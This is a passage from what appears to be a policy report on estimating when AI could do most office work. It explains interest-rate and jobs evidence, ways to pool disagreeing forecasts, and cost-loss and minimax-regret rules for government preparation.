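Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* that bond markets offer a broader test. People have less reason to save now if they expect to be much richer in ten years, or if they fear that AI will kill them. Investors who took either possibility seriously should therefore demand high real interest rates, meaning high returns after inflation, on long-term loans.

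In the simplest version of the theory,

r = ρ + γg

where r is the real interest rate, g is the expected growth of consumption per person, ρ is how much people prefer to have money sooner, and γ is how quickly extra money loses its value to them as they get richer. With ρ at 1 percent, γ at 1 and growth at 2 percent, the rate is 3 percent. If investors instead saw a 10 percent chance of growth at 30 percent a year, average expected growth would be 4.8 percent and the rate would be close to 6 percent.

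Real rates were well below that in late 2025, when 30-year inflation-protected US government bonds paid roughly 2.5 percent. Short-term rates do not suggest a boom either, though they are weak evidence of what investors expect in the 2030s because the Federal Reserve sets its main rate to control inflation. Inquisitr's *U.S. employers shed 6,000 jobs even as unemployment rate falls to 4%* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve is widely expected to raise that rate to about 4.1 percent on 9 December. Inflation is 3.7 percent, so the real rate would be about 0.4 percent.

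Low long-term rates are good evidence that most investors do not expect explosive growth, but much weaker evidence about whether they expect AI to automate office work. If automation raised annual growth by only one percentage point, real rates would rise by about one point in this example, and government borrowing can cause a change of that size. Automation could also lower rates if office workers who feared for their jobs saved more, or if most of the gains went to wealthy people who save most of their income. Andrews and Farboodi, in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), found that long-term rates usually fell after major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. On a standard model, this means investors became less optimistic about growth or less worried about extreme outcomes. Investors may also be wrong, since few bond traders have studied what AI can do.

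### How late the figures arrive

Job and revenue figures mainly measure deployment. They show fairly clearly that AI was not doing most office work in mid-2026, because employment in the most exposed occupations was still higher than in 2022. The executives' forecast of a 0.7 percent fall in employment over three years suggests that few firms planned to replace most of their office staff by 2029.

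The same figures would reveal the capability milestone only after a delay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues published payroll data about two months after the last month covered, but Tucker's 2026 study used official records that ended in mid-2025. Suppose AI reached the milestone in January 2027 and large employers began to cut hiring that autumn. Researchers might not see the change in official records until late 2028, and would then need more time to rule out interest rates and remote work as the cause. Unemployment could still be close to 4 percent more than a year after AI became able to do most office work.

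## Combining the evidence into probabilities for two, five and ten years

Because job figures arrive so late, an official who needs a probability today has to build one from forecasts, trends and tests that disagree. One way to do it has seven steps:

1. Fix one milestone and the dates that matter.
2. Convert every forecast to that milestone and those dates.
3. Group the forecasts that rely on the same evidence.
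4. Give each group a weight, so that the weights add up to 100 percent.
5. Pool the groups' probabilities.
6. Change the inputs one at a time to find out which ones matter.
7. Write down the reasons for each number, with the date.

The result still depends on judgement, but colleagues can see and dispute each judgement. The example below uses the steps to estimate the probability of reaching the capability milestone by December 2028, December 2031 and December 2036. Its inputs are illustrative, and readers can replace any they disagree with.

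### Converting forecasts to one milestone

A forecast for TED-AI can't go straight into the calculation, because TED-AI has to match top experts and has no cost limit. AI could reach the capability milestone by a given date in two ways. TED-AI could exist and be cheap enough for ordinary office work, or weaker AI could turn out to be good enough. So

P(capability) = T × a + (1 − T) × b

where T is the chance of TED-AI by that date, a is the chance that affordable AI can do most office work if TED-AI exists, and b is the same chance if it doesn't. Lifland and colleagues give TED-AI a 35 to 65 percent chance before 2028. Someone they had persuaded might put T at 60 percent for December 2028, a year later, with a at 85 percent and b at 35 percent. The chance of reaching the capability milestone would then be 0.51 + 0.14, or 65 percent.

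Forecasts given as dates also need converting into probabilities for the chosen years. In February, Metaculus forecasters gave AGI a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50 percent chance by 2033. The chance that it has not arrived therefore falls from 75 to 50 percent over those four years. If that chance falls by the same proportion each year, it will be about 61 percent in 2031 (√(0.75 × 0.50)), so the forecast implies about a 39 percent chance of AGI by then.

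Some forecasts give only a rough limit. The LEAP experts' answers imply less than a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2036, but under a much stricter definition than the capability milestone. They would probably give the milestone a higher chance, but nobody has asked them how much higher.

### Grouping sources that share evidence

METR published its estimate of Anthropic's progress on 5 November. The next day, Cotra used it in a post to argue that superintelligence could be a year away. Four days later, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecast to 2027 and named METR's report as the biggest single reason. Cotra had not worked on the report or seen the unredacted version, and she thanked Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments on her post. An official who reads all three publications should therefore treat them as interpretations of one measurement by people who talk to one another, not as three independent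 pieces of evidence.

Eric Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), has a simple example of why this matters. A coin has an unknown bias, and every degree of bias is equally likely. Two experts each watch one toss, see heads, and conclude that the next toss has a 2/3 chance of heads. If they watched the same toss, the right combined answer is still 2/3. If they watched different tosses, the coin has come up heads twice and the right answer is 3/4. Both experts say 2/3 in either case, so nobody can combine their estimates correctly without knowing whether they watched the same toss.

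The same mistake can cause large errors in AI forecasts. Suppose two forecasters each gave the capability milestone a 20 percent chance by December 2028, read METR's report, and moved to 50 percent. Each has multiplied the odds by four, from 1:4 to 1:1. Someone who treated the two updates as independent evidence would multiply by four twice and get odds of 4:1, or 80 percent. Adding a third forecaster who made the same update after reading the report would raise the figure to 94 percent. The correct answer is 50 percent however many forecasters read the report, because they are all responding to the same evidence.

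Averaging the forecasts prevents this overconfidence, but a report that many forecasts rely on can still count too often. If four forecasts of 60 percent rely on METR's report, one of 20 percent on capability trends and one of 10 percent on surveys, the plain average is 45 percent. Averaging within each group and then across the three groups gives 30 percent. *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (2021) derives the same method for experts who fall into independent clusters, with a weight for each cluster.

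AI forecasts can't be divided into fully independent groups, because nearly everyone in the field looks at the same benchmarks. The aim of grouping them is to avoid the worst double counting.

### The linear pool

A linear pool is a weighted average of probabilities:

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃

Each p is the probability that one view gives, and each w is the chance that this view is roughly right. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) show in *Every pooling rule has its world* that this rule is correct when exactly one of several alternatives applies and nobody knows which. In their example, someone asks a yes-or-no question about "Cambridge" without saying which one. If the probability of a yes is 30 percent for the English city and 80 percent for the one in Massachusetts, and the two cities are equally likely to be meant, the overall probability is 55 percent.

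Much of the dispute over when AI could replace most office work is about whether progress will keep speeding up because AI helps with research, continue at about its present rate, or slow down.

| View | By December 2028 | By December 2031 | By December 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: research feedback | 65% | 85% | 93% |
| B: present trends continue | 20% | 55% | 80% |
| C: slow progress | 3% | 12% | 30% |

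Under View A, METR's estimate of doubled progress at Anthropic marks the start of a lasting acceleration. Its 65 percent was calculated above from the TED-AI forecast. The 7 percent chance of a wait beyond 2036 covers the possibility that AI becomes superb at research but still can't learn ordinary jobs, or costs too much.

In view B, the time horizon keeps doubling every four to seven months. AI would then start completing month-long software tasks with 80 percent reliability between April 2028 and September 2029. Most office work would probably come later, because horizons outside software seem to be shorter and many offices need far fewer errors. The probability therefore rises most between 2028 and 2031.

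View C gives more weight to what current AI lacks, such as the ability to learn from months on the job, and to possible shortages of electricity, data and money around 2030. The 2023 survey's median of 2047 and the LEAP experts' dates fit this view best. View C's two-year probability is close to the 2.7 percent from Laplace's rule, but its ten-year probability is well above the rule's 12 percent because AI can already do some office tasks.

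Sarma and colleagues also advise officials to look for the models of technological change behind the forecasts instead of simply averaging the forecasts. They describe people who expect larger versions of current systems to be enough, people who think AI needs new methods, and "economic skeptics" who expect slow adoption. The economic skeptics should not get separate weight here, since they may agree with view A about what AI will be able to do. Their arguments belong in the estimate of the gap between capability and deployment.

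Three officials who accept the table but trust the views differently would get these results.

| Weights (A/B/C) | By December 2028 | By December 2031 | By December 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30/40/30 | 28% | 51% | 69% |
| 10/40/50 | 16% | 37% | 56% |
| 50/35/15 | 40% | 64% | 79% |

For the first official, the two-year figure is 0.3 × 65 + 0.4 × 20 + 0.3 × 3 = 28.4 percent.

There is no formula for the weights. Sarma and colleagues find no empirical basis for deciding whether AI researchers' knowledge of the technology or superforecasters' skill at forecasting should count for more here. An official can at least check what each view has predicted correctly so far. View B has predicted benchmark results well, and view C's caution has been right about employment, though the employment record is mainly evidence about deployment. There are two reasons not to give view A most of the weight: it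 rests on about a year of data from one company, and Google DeepMind's index has been steady.

### Averaging log odds instead

The main rival to the linear pool averages the logarithm of the odds:

ln(P/(1 − P)) = w₁ ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)) + w₂ ln(p₂/(1 − p₂)) + w₃ ln(p₃/(1 − p₃))

Log odds are a natural unit of evidence because each independent piece of evidence adds a fixed amount to them. Averaging them gives more influence to forecasts near 0 or 100 percent. Neyman illustrates the advantage with an example in which a monster is hiding under one of three beds. One expert has looked under the first bed and another under the second. Neither saw the monster, so each splits nearly all the probability between the two beds they haven't checked. The linear pool gives the third bed only about 50 percent, while the logarithmic pool gives it about 95 percent, which is much more sensible.

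Neyman reports that averaging log odds also typically beats the linear pool on real data from ordinary forecasting questions, and that moving the result further from the starting probability often improves the forecast more. That adjustment makes sense when the forecasters hold separate pieces of evidence, but it would be a mistake for a group that had all read METR's report.

With weights of 30/40/30, averaging log odds gives 20, 50 and 75 percent for two, five and ten years, while the linear pool gives 28, 51 and 69 percent. The two-year figures differ most because view C's 3 percent is so close to zero. A government that had decided to act at 25 percent would act if it used the linear pool's two-year figure, but not if it used the log-odds average.

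*Average probabilities, not log odds*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the rule can produce probabilities that don't add up to 100 percent. This happens in the three-view example if an official pools the chance of arrival in each period separately.

| Method | By December 2028 | 2029–2031 | 2032–2036 | Later or never | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 28.4% | 22.7% | 17.8% | 31.1% | 100% |
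| Averaged log odds | 19.6% | 20.5% | 16.4% | 25.4% | 81.9% |

The milestone must fall in one of the four columns, but their probabilities add up to only 81.9 percent. Dividing every figure by 81.9 percent brings the total to 100 percent but raises the two-year figure from 20 to 24 percent. The estimated chance of arrival by 2028 would then depend on whether anyone had also asked about the 2030s.

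The linear pool suits this problem better, because the three views are competing accounts of the same evidence and at most one of them is right. Averaging log odds has worked well mainly when many people forecast the same near-term event and each knew something different. Both are still worth calculating. If they lead to different decisions, the minister should be told before deciding that the decision depends on which method is used.

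*Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of research, warns that the linear pool becomes more spread out as the forecasts differ more, and can end up less confident than the evidence warrants. One alternative in the review is to average the forecasters' dates at each level of probability. If the median dates of the three views were 2028, 2031 and 2050, the 30/40/30 average would be about 2036, whereas the linear pool reaches 50 percent in late 2031. Averaging dates works poorly here because the result depends heavily on the most distant date. Moving view C's median from 2050 to 2100 would add 15 years to the average, and someone who thinks AI may never replace most office work might have no median to average.

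### Finding the inputs that matter

In the 30/40/30 pool, view A contributes 19.5 of the 28.4 percentage points for December 2028. The two-year figure therefore depends mostly on a judgement about whether AI is speeding up AI research. By 2036, view A contributes only 40 percent of the total, and view B matters more.

Moving ten points of weight from view C to view A raises the two-year figure by about six points, the five-year figure by seven and the ten-year figure by six. Cutting view A's two-year probability from 65 to 45 percent lowers the pooled figure by about six points, but doubling view C's from 3 to 6 percent adds less than one. A department with a week to improve its estimate should therefore spend it on view A.

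The ten-year figure depends more on how slow progress could be. If view C gave 50 percent by 2036 instead of 30, the pooled figure would rise from 69 to 75 percent.

Officials should also consider events that none of the three views explicitly includes. For example, a war over Taiwan, where companies make most advanced chips, could stop progress for years. Giving 10 percent of the weight to a fourth view in which AI doesn't reach the milestone before 2037, and shrinking the others' weights in proportion, would lower the pooled figures to 26, 46 and 62 percent.

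A useful record has one line for each probability. For view A, it might say, "The probability is 30 percent because METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has doubled. It is not higher because the evidence covers one company and Google DeepMind reports no speed-up. It would rise if a second company's progress doubled." When the estimate changes six months later, the official can check whether the evidence changed or people in the office only felt differently about it.

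### What the figures imply for deployment

If AI takes at least three years to go from being able to do most office work to doing it, the deployment milestone can arrive by December 2031 only if the capability milestone arrives by December 2028. The five-year chance of deployment therefore cannot exceed the two-year chance of capability. That limit is 28 percent with the 30/40/30 weights, 16 percent for the more sceptical official and 40 percent for the less sceptical one.

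The actual chances would be lower than these figures, because three years is the minimum wait and many employers would take longer. If the wait were 12 years, as it was for office computers after IBM's first personal computer, deployment would not happen by 2036 under any of the views.

The minimum could also be wrong, because the remote-worker argument suggests that some employers could adopt fully competent AI within a year. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that the gap is one year, and otherwise it is at least three years. The pooled chance of capability by December 2030 is about 44 percent, so the limit for deployment by 2031 becomes 0.25 × 44 + 0.75 × 28, or about 32 percent. This assumes that the gap is equally likely to be short whenever capability arrives. If short gaps are more likely in view A, where AI might help with its own adoption, the limit would be somewhat higher.

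### Updating when new evidence arrives

We use Bayes' rule to update the weights. We multiply each view's weight by the chance of seeing the new evidence if that view is right, then divide each result by the sum of the results so that the weights again add up to 100 percent.

For example, an outside assessment might find that a second leading company has doubled its pace of progress. Taken at face value, this finding might have a 60 percent chance of appearing if view A is right, 20 percent if view B is right and 10 percent if view C is right. Multiplying these chances by the views' current weights gives 0.18, 0.08 and 0.03, which add up to 0.29. View A's weight therefore rises from 30 to 62 percent (0.18 divided by 0.29), and this one report raises the two-year probability from 28 to 46 percent.

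That is too much, because reports can be wrong. The company might have tuned its models to the benchmarks, or gained from a new training method that works only once. If there is a 50 percent chance that the finding has such an explanation, and it would then be 30 percent likely under every view, the chance of seeing it if view A is right is 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 30, or 45 percent. The figures for the other views also move halfway toward 30 percent, which brings them all closer together.

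| View | Weight before | Chance of the finding, allowing for error | Product | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: research feedback | 30% | 45% | 0.135 | 46% |
| B: present trends continue | 40% | 25% | 0.100 | 34% |
| C: slow progress | 30% | 20% | 0.060 | 20% |

With these weights, the pooled probabilities are 37 percent for two years, 60 percent for five and 76 percent for ten. The report still adds nine points to the two-year figure, down from 18.

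To help catch an exaggerated response, the official should also work out, before reading the assessment, what to believe if it finds no doubling. On the same figures, view A's weight would then fall to 23 percent and the two-year probability to 25 percent. Someone who would raise the estimate after a positive result but not lower it after a negative one is counting only the evidence for one side.

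The calculation should use each piece of evidence once. METR's November estimate is already a reason for giving view A a weight of 30 percent, so another article about that estimate should not change the weight. Making small updates also leaves less to undo later. A ministry that had rewritten its plans each time Kokotajlo's median moved in 2025 and 2026 would have wasted a lot of work.

### Forecasts that assume no slowdown

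The 2027 forecast by Lifland and colleagues assumes that nobody substantially and deliberately slows AI development. A school authority in a small country can't cause such a slowdown, so it needs a probability that allows for one:

P = (1 − s) × P(no slowdown) + s × P(slowdown)

where s is the chance of a slowdown. If view A gives the milestone a 65 percent chance by December 2028 without a slowdown and 25 percent with one, and s is 20 percent, the overall figure is 57 percent. Adjusting only view A would reduce the 30/40/30 pool from 28 to 26 percent. The other two views would need similar adjustments.

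An American president who is deciding whether to order a slowdown should use the two separate figures, 65 percent without a slowdown and 25 percent with one, rather than the 57 percent, which includes an adviser's guess about what the president will do. The difference between the two figures is the estimated effect of ordering a slowdown. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasters ask questions in this conditional form. They point out that a decision-maker who knows only that an event has a 20 percent chance learns little about whether a particular action would change that chance.

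Forecasts can also influence what they predict. In the 1960s, Gordon Moore noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling at regular intervals. He later called this pattern "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because the semiconductor industry had come to plan around it and any company that fell behind that pace risked losing to its rivals.

Forecasts of early AGI attract money and talented people to AI companies, which may bring the date forward, but they also alarm governments, which may push it back. Forecasts of late AGI may delay it by reducing investment, or bring it forward by making officials complacent. Lifland and colleagues publish their forecast partly to bring about an industry-wide pause and then an international agreement. If governments agreed to both in early 2027 and TED-AI did not arrive that year, that would not show the forecast was wrong. Officials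 who keep a record of forecasts should therefore write beside each number the condition it depends on, such as no pause, and leave the forecast unscored if that condition fails.

### Whether disagreement calls for a broad distribution

Ord argues that the lasting disagreement among informed people is a reason for a broad distribution. Someone who confidently picks a narrow range of years must think it very unlikely that any equally well-informed person whose forecast falls outside that range sees things more clearly. But when two equally well-informed people disagree, the other person is right about half the time. The forecasters also come from different fields, and no one is in a good position to judge all their arguments. Many of them, including Kokotajlo, have broad distributions themselves. Ord suggests that a mixture of Kokotajlo's, Cotra's and Erdil's 2023 forecasts would be a reasonable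 estimate. Such a mixture is a linear pool.

Ord's own distribution (median 2038, 80 percent interval from 3 to 100 years) is for transformative AI, by which he means AI that could take over the world and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He gives it about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years. The 30/40/30 pool gives the capability milestone a 51 percent chance over a similar period. Much of that gap could come from the difference between the milestones, since AI could process most insurance claims and tax returns without being able to take over the world. Ord also wrote before METR's November report.

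The obvious objection to weighting forecasters equally is that some know more than others. Anthropic's researchers have seen the evidence that the company removed from METR's report, unlike an academic who answered a survey in 2023. If one forecaster in ten has seen a decisive unpublished result, an equal average will reflect little of it. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) shows that averages in general give the right weight to information everyone has but too little to information only one person has. A decision-maker who sees only the final numbers can't separate the two.

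The objection is a good reason to give insiders extra weight on questions about their own work, but it does not justify a narrow distribution, because people with access to the evidence have not reached agreement. METR says that its own staff and Anthropic's researchers remain significantly uncertain about how to combine the unpublished evidence. The insiders' advantage is also limited to AI research.

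An official can't identify the best-informed people by how confident they are, either. A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* simulated experts who watched the same process but stopped at different times. Those who watched longest tended to give the most extreme probabilities, so averaging log odds, which favours extreme forecasts, was more accurate. In the three-view example, though, the most extreme two-year forecast is view C's 3 percent, so averaging log odds would favour the sceptics, who are mostly outside the companies.

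Disagreement is a good reason to keep some probability on both early and late dates, but Ord's argument doesn't settle how much to put on each, which is the hardest part of the problem. The 10/40/50 and 50/35/15 pools are both broad, yet one gives the capability milestone a 16 percent chance by December 2028 and the other gives it 40 percent. The right weights depend on the evidence for each view.

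Suppose an official finds the insiders convincing enough to give view A 80 percent of the weight, view B 15 percent and view C 5 percent. The pooled probabilities for two, five and ten years are 55, 77 and 88 percent. Even this official should expect a 45 percent chance that AI still can't do most office work in December 2028, and a 12 percent chance that it can't in December 2036.

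## Deciding when the probabilities are disputed

The three officials who weighted the views differently put the chance of reaching the capability milestone by December 2031 at 37, 51 and 64 percent. They can still agree on many decisions even if they never agree on a figure, because some measures are worth their cost at all three probabilities and others at none.

### The threshold rule

Suppose a government can buy a protective measure at cost C. If it does not buy the measure and the milestone arrives by December 2031, the government suffers a loss L that the measure would have prevented.

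| | Milestone arrives in time | Milestone does not arrive in time |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | C | C |
| Don't prepare | L | 0 |

CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, uses the same table to work out what a weather forecast is worth. Preparing costs C either way. Not preparing costs L with probability p and nothing otherwise, an average of pL. Preparing is therefore cheaper on average if pL is greater than C, or

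p > C / L

In *Decisions, decisions…!*, Palmer and Richardson describe a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss from bad weather. The precaution is worth taking whenever the forecast chance of bad weather exceeds 10 percent.

Suppose two measures would each avert a loss of 10 units, where a unit might be $100 million. The first costs 1 unit and sets up a small team to test AI on the government's own work and plan for what AI may soon be able to do. The second costs 6 units and rebuilds the systems that check tax returns and benefit claims, so that they can cope with large numbers of convincing false applications written by AI.

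| Official's probability | Expected loss without preparing | Testing team (cost 1) | Rebuilt checks (cost 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37% | 3.7 | Buy | Don't buy |
| 51% | 5.1 | Buy | Don't buy |
| 64% | 6.4 | Buy | Buy |

All three officials should fund the testing team, because their estimates are all above its 10 percent threshold. Even someone who relied entirely on the slow-progress view would estimate 12 percent and should fund it too. Only an estimate below 10 percent, such as the 6.6 percent from Laplace's rule, would be a reason not to.

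The threshold for the rebuilt checks is 60 percent, so the choice depends on how much weight each official gives to each view. The middle official would reach 60 percent by moving about 12 points of weight from the slow-progress view to the research-feedback view. A better estimate of the date could change the decision about the checks but not the one about the testing team, which the officials can discuss without arguing about the date.

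L is the loss the measure would prevent, which is usually much smaller than the total damage AI might do. If the total damage would be 50 units and the measure would reduce it by a fifth, L is 10. A measure may be useful even if the milestone does not arrive. If the testing team's work were worth 0.4 units to the government either way, its net cost would fall to 0.6 and its threshold to 6 percent.

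The probability must also be for the event that causes the loss. False applications could become a problem as soon as capable AI exists, but a scheme to retrain clerks protects them from losses that begin only when AI is deployed. If deployment takes at least three years, its five-year probability is at most 16, 28 or 40 percent for the three officials. A retraining scheme that cost 6 and averted a loss of 10 would not be worthwhile under any of these estimates, because the probability would have to be above 60 percent.

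Average costs can be a poor guide when a loss would be ruinous. The course notes for the University of Utah's *Meteorology 5540* warn that a catastrophe whose probability is below the threshold may still bankrupt someone who took no precautions. If every unit matters equally, a 5 percent chance of losing 10 units does not justify spending 1 unit on prevention. But if that loss would leave a town unable to pay its staff, the town might reasonably treat it as three times as bad, which would lower its threshold from 10 percent to 3.3 percent and justify the spending.

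### What better information is worth

Ronald Howard worked out how to put a price on information in a 1966 paper, *Information Value Theory*, reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984). His method calculates the most a decision-maker should pay an imaginary clairvoyant to reveal an uncertain fact.

Without more information, the official who puts the probability at 51 percent doesn't rebuild the checks and expects to lose 5.1 units. If the official could first learn for certain whether the milestone would arrive by December 2031, they would rebuild the checks only if it would, and the expected loss would be 0.51 × 6, or 3.06 units. The information is therefore worth 5.1 − 3.06, or about 2 units. No study can be worth more than that for this decision, because a study can at most settle whether the milestone will arrive by then.

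The clairvoyant's answer is worth about 1.5 units when the probability is 37 percent and about 2.2 when it is 64 percent. Its value peaks at 2.4 units at 60 percent, where the official has no reason to prefer either choice. CAWCR describes a similar pattern for real weather forecasts, which have the greatest relative value for users whose cost-loss ratio equals the usual chance of the event.

A real study is usually worth far less, as the earlier example of an outside assessment at a second AI company shows. After allowing for possible error, a finding that the company had doubled its pace of progress would raise the middle official's five-year probability from 51 to just under 60 percent, and a finding that it had not would lower it to 47 percent. The official would leave the checks alone in both cases, so the assessment is worth nothing for this decision, even though it would change the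 probability.

The assessment would have some value if the official could rule out errors and one-off explanations. It would have a 29 percent chance of finding a doubling, which would raise the five-year probability to 69 percent. Rebuilding the checks would then save 0.9 units on average. Multiplying that saving by the 29 percent chance gives the assessment a value of about 0.27 units, roughly an eighth of the value of the clairvoyant's answer. At $100 million a unit, if the assessment had no other use, the government should pay at most $27 million for it, and only if the result came in time to act on.

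For the testing team, the clairvoyant's answer is still worth about half a unit, because the government could avoid paying for the team if the milestone were not coming. But a study that might move the probability from 51 percent to 40 or 60 is worth nothing, since all three figures are far above 10 percent.

The most uncertain quantity isn't always the one most worth studying. In Howard's example, a company is bidding for a contract. Its own costs could be anything from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid anything from 0 to 2. Learning the rival bid is worth 27 times as much to the company as learning its own costs, although the rival bid's range is only twice as wide. If the company knows the rival bid, it can win the contract at the best possible price, or stay out if that price is too low. Knowing its own costs helps it much less in choosing a bid.

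An official might similarly learn more from studying the loss than the date. If the rebuilt checks would avert 15 units of loss instead of 10, the probability needed to justify buying them would fall from 60 to 40 percent, and the official whose estimate is 51 percent should buy them. Investigators could test within months how many false applications the present checks miss, while the argument over timelines may last for years.

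### Minimax regret

Some officials will object that nobody knows p well enough to use it. *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (Savage, 1951) develops a rule called minimax regret that doesn't use probabilities. The regret of a choice is how much worse it turns out than the best choice would have, given what happened. The rule selects the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

| Choice | Regret if the milestone arrives in time | Regret if it does not | Largest regret |
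|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the testing team | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Don't buy the testing team | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Rebuild the checks | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Don't rebuild the checks | 4 | 0 | 4 |

An official who follows this rule pays for the testing team and leaves the checks alone. The official would still leave the checks alone at 64 percent, even though the threshold rule favours rebuilding them at that probability because the cost of 6 is less than the expected loss of 6.4.

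The largest regret from buying a measure is C, and the largest from not buying it is L − C, so minimax regret favours buying whenever C is less than half of L. The threshold rule gives the same result at a probability of 50 percent. An official who adopts minimax regret to avoid choosing a probability therefore acts as if it were 50 percent. That is close to the middle official's estimate, but it would be a strange figure for a milestone that everyone expected in 2080.

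The result changes if the government can buy part of a measure. Suppose it could rebuild 40 percent of the checks for 2.4 units and avert 4 units of loss. Its regret would be 2.4 units whether or not the milestone arrived, which is lower than the largest regret from rebuilding all of the checks or none. Minimax regret therefore provides a natural argument for partial measures, whereas the threshold rule leads to all or nothing when costs and benefits rise in proportion.

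TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) recommends the rule for elected decision-makers, who may have to justify their choices later. A choice that is easy to defend helps a minister, but it can still have been a poor one given the evidence available.

Savage's *Foundations of Statistics* (1972) treats minimax regret as a rule of thumb that nobody could defend in every case. The rule is most persuasive when the option it picks has a much smaller maximum regret than the alternatives. This is true of the testing team, because buying it risks a regret of 1 and not buying it risks 9. The rule is less persuasive for the rebuilt checks, because buying them risks a regret of 6 and not buying them risks 4, so the official could make a serious mistake either way.

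Savage's example of the rule going wrong is a technology forecast. In the early 1950s, someone offers an even-money bet that the internal combustion engine will be obsolete in American cars by 1970. If random choices are allowed, minimising the largest regret means tossing a coin to decide whether to accept. Almost anyone would have refused outright, because they knew enough about cars to think the change unlikely. That knowledge doesn't affect the rule's result, because the rule doesn't use probabilities.

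The statistician Herman Chernoff raised a different objection, which Savage also discusses. Adding an option that nobody chooses can reverse the choice between the others. Suppose the government could also redesign the whole tax and benefits system around AI. The redesign would cost 9 units if the milestone did not arrive in time, but only 3 if it did, because AI would then run the new system cheaply. If the milestone arrives, the lowest possible cost is now 3 units, so the regret from leaving the checks alone rises from 4 to 7. The largest regrets are 9 for the redesign, 7 for doing nothing and 6 for rebuilding the checks. The official therefore rebuilds the checks, but would have left them alone if the redesign had not been an option.

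Savage's version for groups is closer to the officials' problem. It applies to people who want the same things but disagree about probabilities, such as the members of a jury. Each person uses their own probabilities to work out how much worse each option is than the one they would choose alone. The group then picks the option whose largest figure is smallest. The largest figure for rebuilding the checks is 2.3 units, from the official at 37 percent. The group should therefore leave the checks alone, because the largest figure for that option is only 0.4 units, from the official at 64 percent.

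Savage calls this version flagrantly undemocratic, because the number of people who hold an opinion makes no difference. Suppose a fourth official believed only the research-feedback view, which puts the probability at 85 percent. That official would judge leaving the checks alone to be 2.5 units worse than the best option. The group would then have to rebuild the checks, even if a hundred colleagues put the probability at 51 percent. Members could also exaggerate their probabilities to get their way.

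### Maximin and the precautionary principle

Maximin means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It comes from the work of the statistician Abraham Wald, chiefly *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950). The worst outcome of buying either measure is its cost, and the worst outcome of buying neither is a loss of 10, so an official who follows maximin buys both. The same official would spend 9.9 units to avert a loss of 10, however unlikely.

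Savage's main objection to maximin is that evidence makes no difference to the decision. For example, someone about to climb a ladder realises that it might be defective. A new ladder costs 1 unit, an injury would mean a loss of 10, and using a sound ladder brings a gain of 1. Under maximin, the person throws the old ladder away even after many tests have found no defect, because no test reduces the chance of a defect to zero. A government that followed maximin would likewise have no reason to pay for any study of AI timelines.

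The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested taking a weighted average of the best and worst outcomes, with a "coefficient of optimism" as the weight on the best. Leaving the checks alone costs 0 at best and 10 at worst, while rebuilding them always costs 6. The official should therefore leave them alone if the coefficient is above 40 percent. When there are only two possible futures, as here, choosing the coefficient amounts to choosing a probability.

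Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951) compared such rules by their axioms, the basic properties each one satisfies. Maximin avoids the inconsistency that Chernoff found in minimax regret but ignores evidence that minimax regret can use, so an official who gives up probabilities has to accept one flaw or the other.

The precautionary principle is less exact and has several versions. In the 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty should not be a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This version fits the threshold rule well, because the rule can also justify acting well short of certainty. For example, the testing team is worth funding at a probability of 37 percent.

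A stronger version of the precautionary principle says that nobody may do something potentially dangerous until they have shown that it is safe. The standard objection is that inaction and regulation can also be dangerous. A ban on AI in benefit offices might prevent wrongful refusals, but it might also leave sick people waiting months for money that AI could have approved in a day. If the government must reject every option that hasn't been shown to be safe, it can neither ban the system nor allow it. The strong version is more useful when only one of the options could do irreversible harm.

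### Whether under-preparing costs more than over-preparing

Many people who want governments to plan for early arrival argue that being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too soon. Sarma and colleagues describe both cases. If AI transforms society in the early 2030s and governments are not ready, companies may deploy dangerous systems without safeguards, regulators may improvise badly, and better-organised countries may gain an advantage. If it happens in 2050, a government that began preparing in the 2020s will have paid early for technical staff, testing and monitoring, all of which it could use in the meantime.

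In terms of the threshold rule, this claim means that C is small compared with L. If that is true of a measure, an official can support the measure without expecting AI to be able to replace most office work soon.

The case against is that C is larger than the budgeted amount. Money and staff devoted to a speculative danger can't go to present problems or useful applications of AI. Large companies can afford compliance costs that would bankrupt a start-up, so early regulation may entrench the firms it was supposed to control. Restrictions on openly released models can concentrate power in the same few companies. Rules that officials write before they understand the technology may also block defensive uses, such as AI that finds security flaws, and discourage research without anyone noticing the loss.

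Suppose a licensing scheme for AI office software costs 1 unit to run and averts a loss of 10 units. Based on the running cost alone, its threshold is 10 percent. If the scheme also costs the public 5 units through higher prices and delayed products, the total cost is 6 units and the threshold is 60 percent, so two of the three officials should oppose it.

Each side can fairly accuse the other of overlooking costs. Sarma and colleagues note that the harm from being unprepared would be conspicuous and easy to blame on someone, while the costs of excessive caution are spread widely and appear later. A minister who fears a scandal may therefore regulate too much. But ministers also postpone spending on disasters that may happen after they leave office, so political incentives do not consistently favour too much caution or too little.

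The asymmetry argument can also justify almost any spending. Someone who puts the possible loss at a million units can defend a measure costing 100 units even if the chance of the loss is 1 in 5,000. The same argument would justify further measures.

Part of the solution is to count only what each additional measure would achieve. Suppose one testing team would avert a loss of 10 units, a second would avert another 3 and a third another 1, and each costs 1. Their thresholds are 10, 33 and 100 percent. All three officials should pay for two teams and refuse the third, however large the total danger is. This is harder when nobody can estimate what a measure would achieve. Officials should then be suspicious if the case for it depends entirely on the size of the catastrophe. Similar reasoning would support spending on preventing pandemics or nuclear war, so officials should also compare the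 measure with the best use of the money there.

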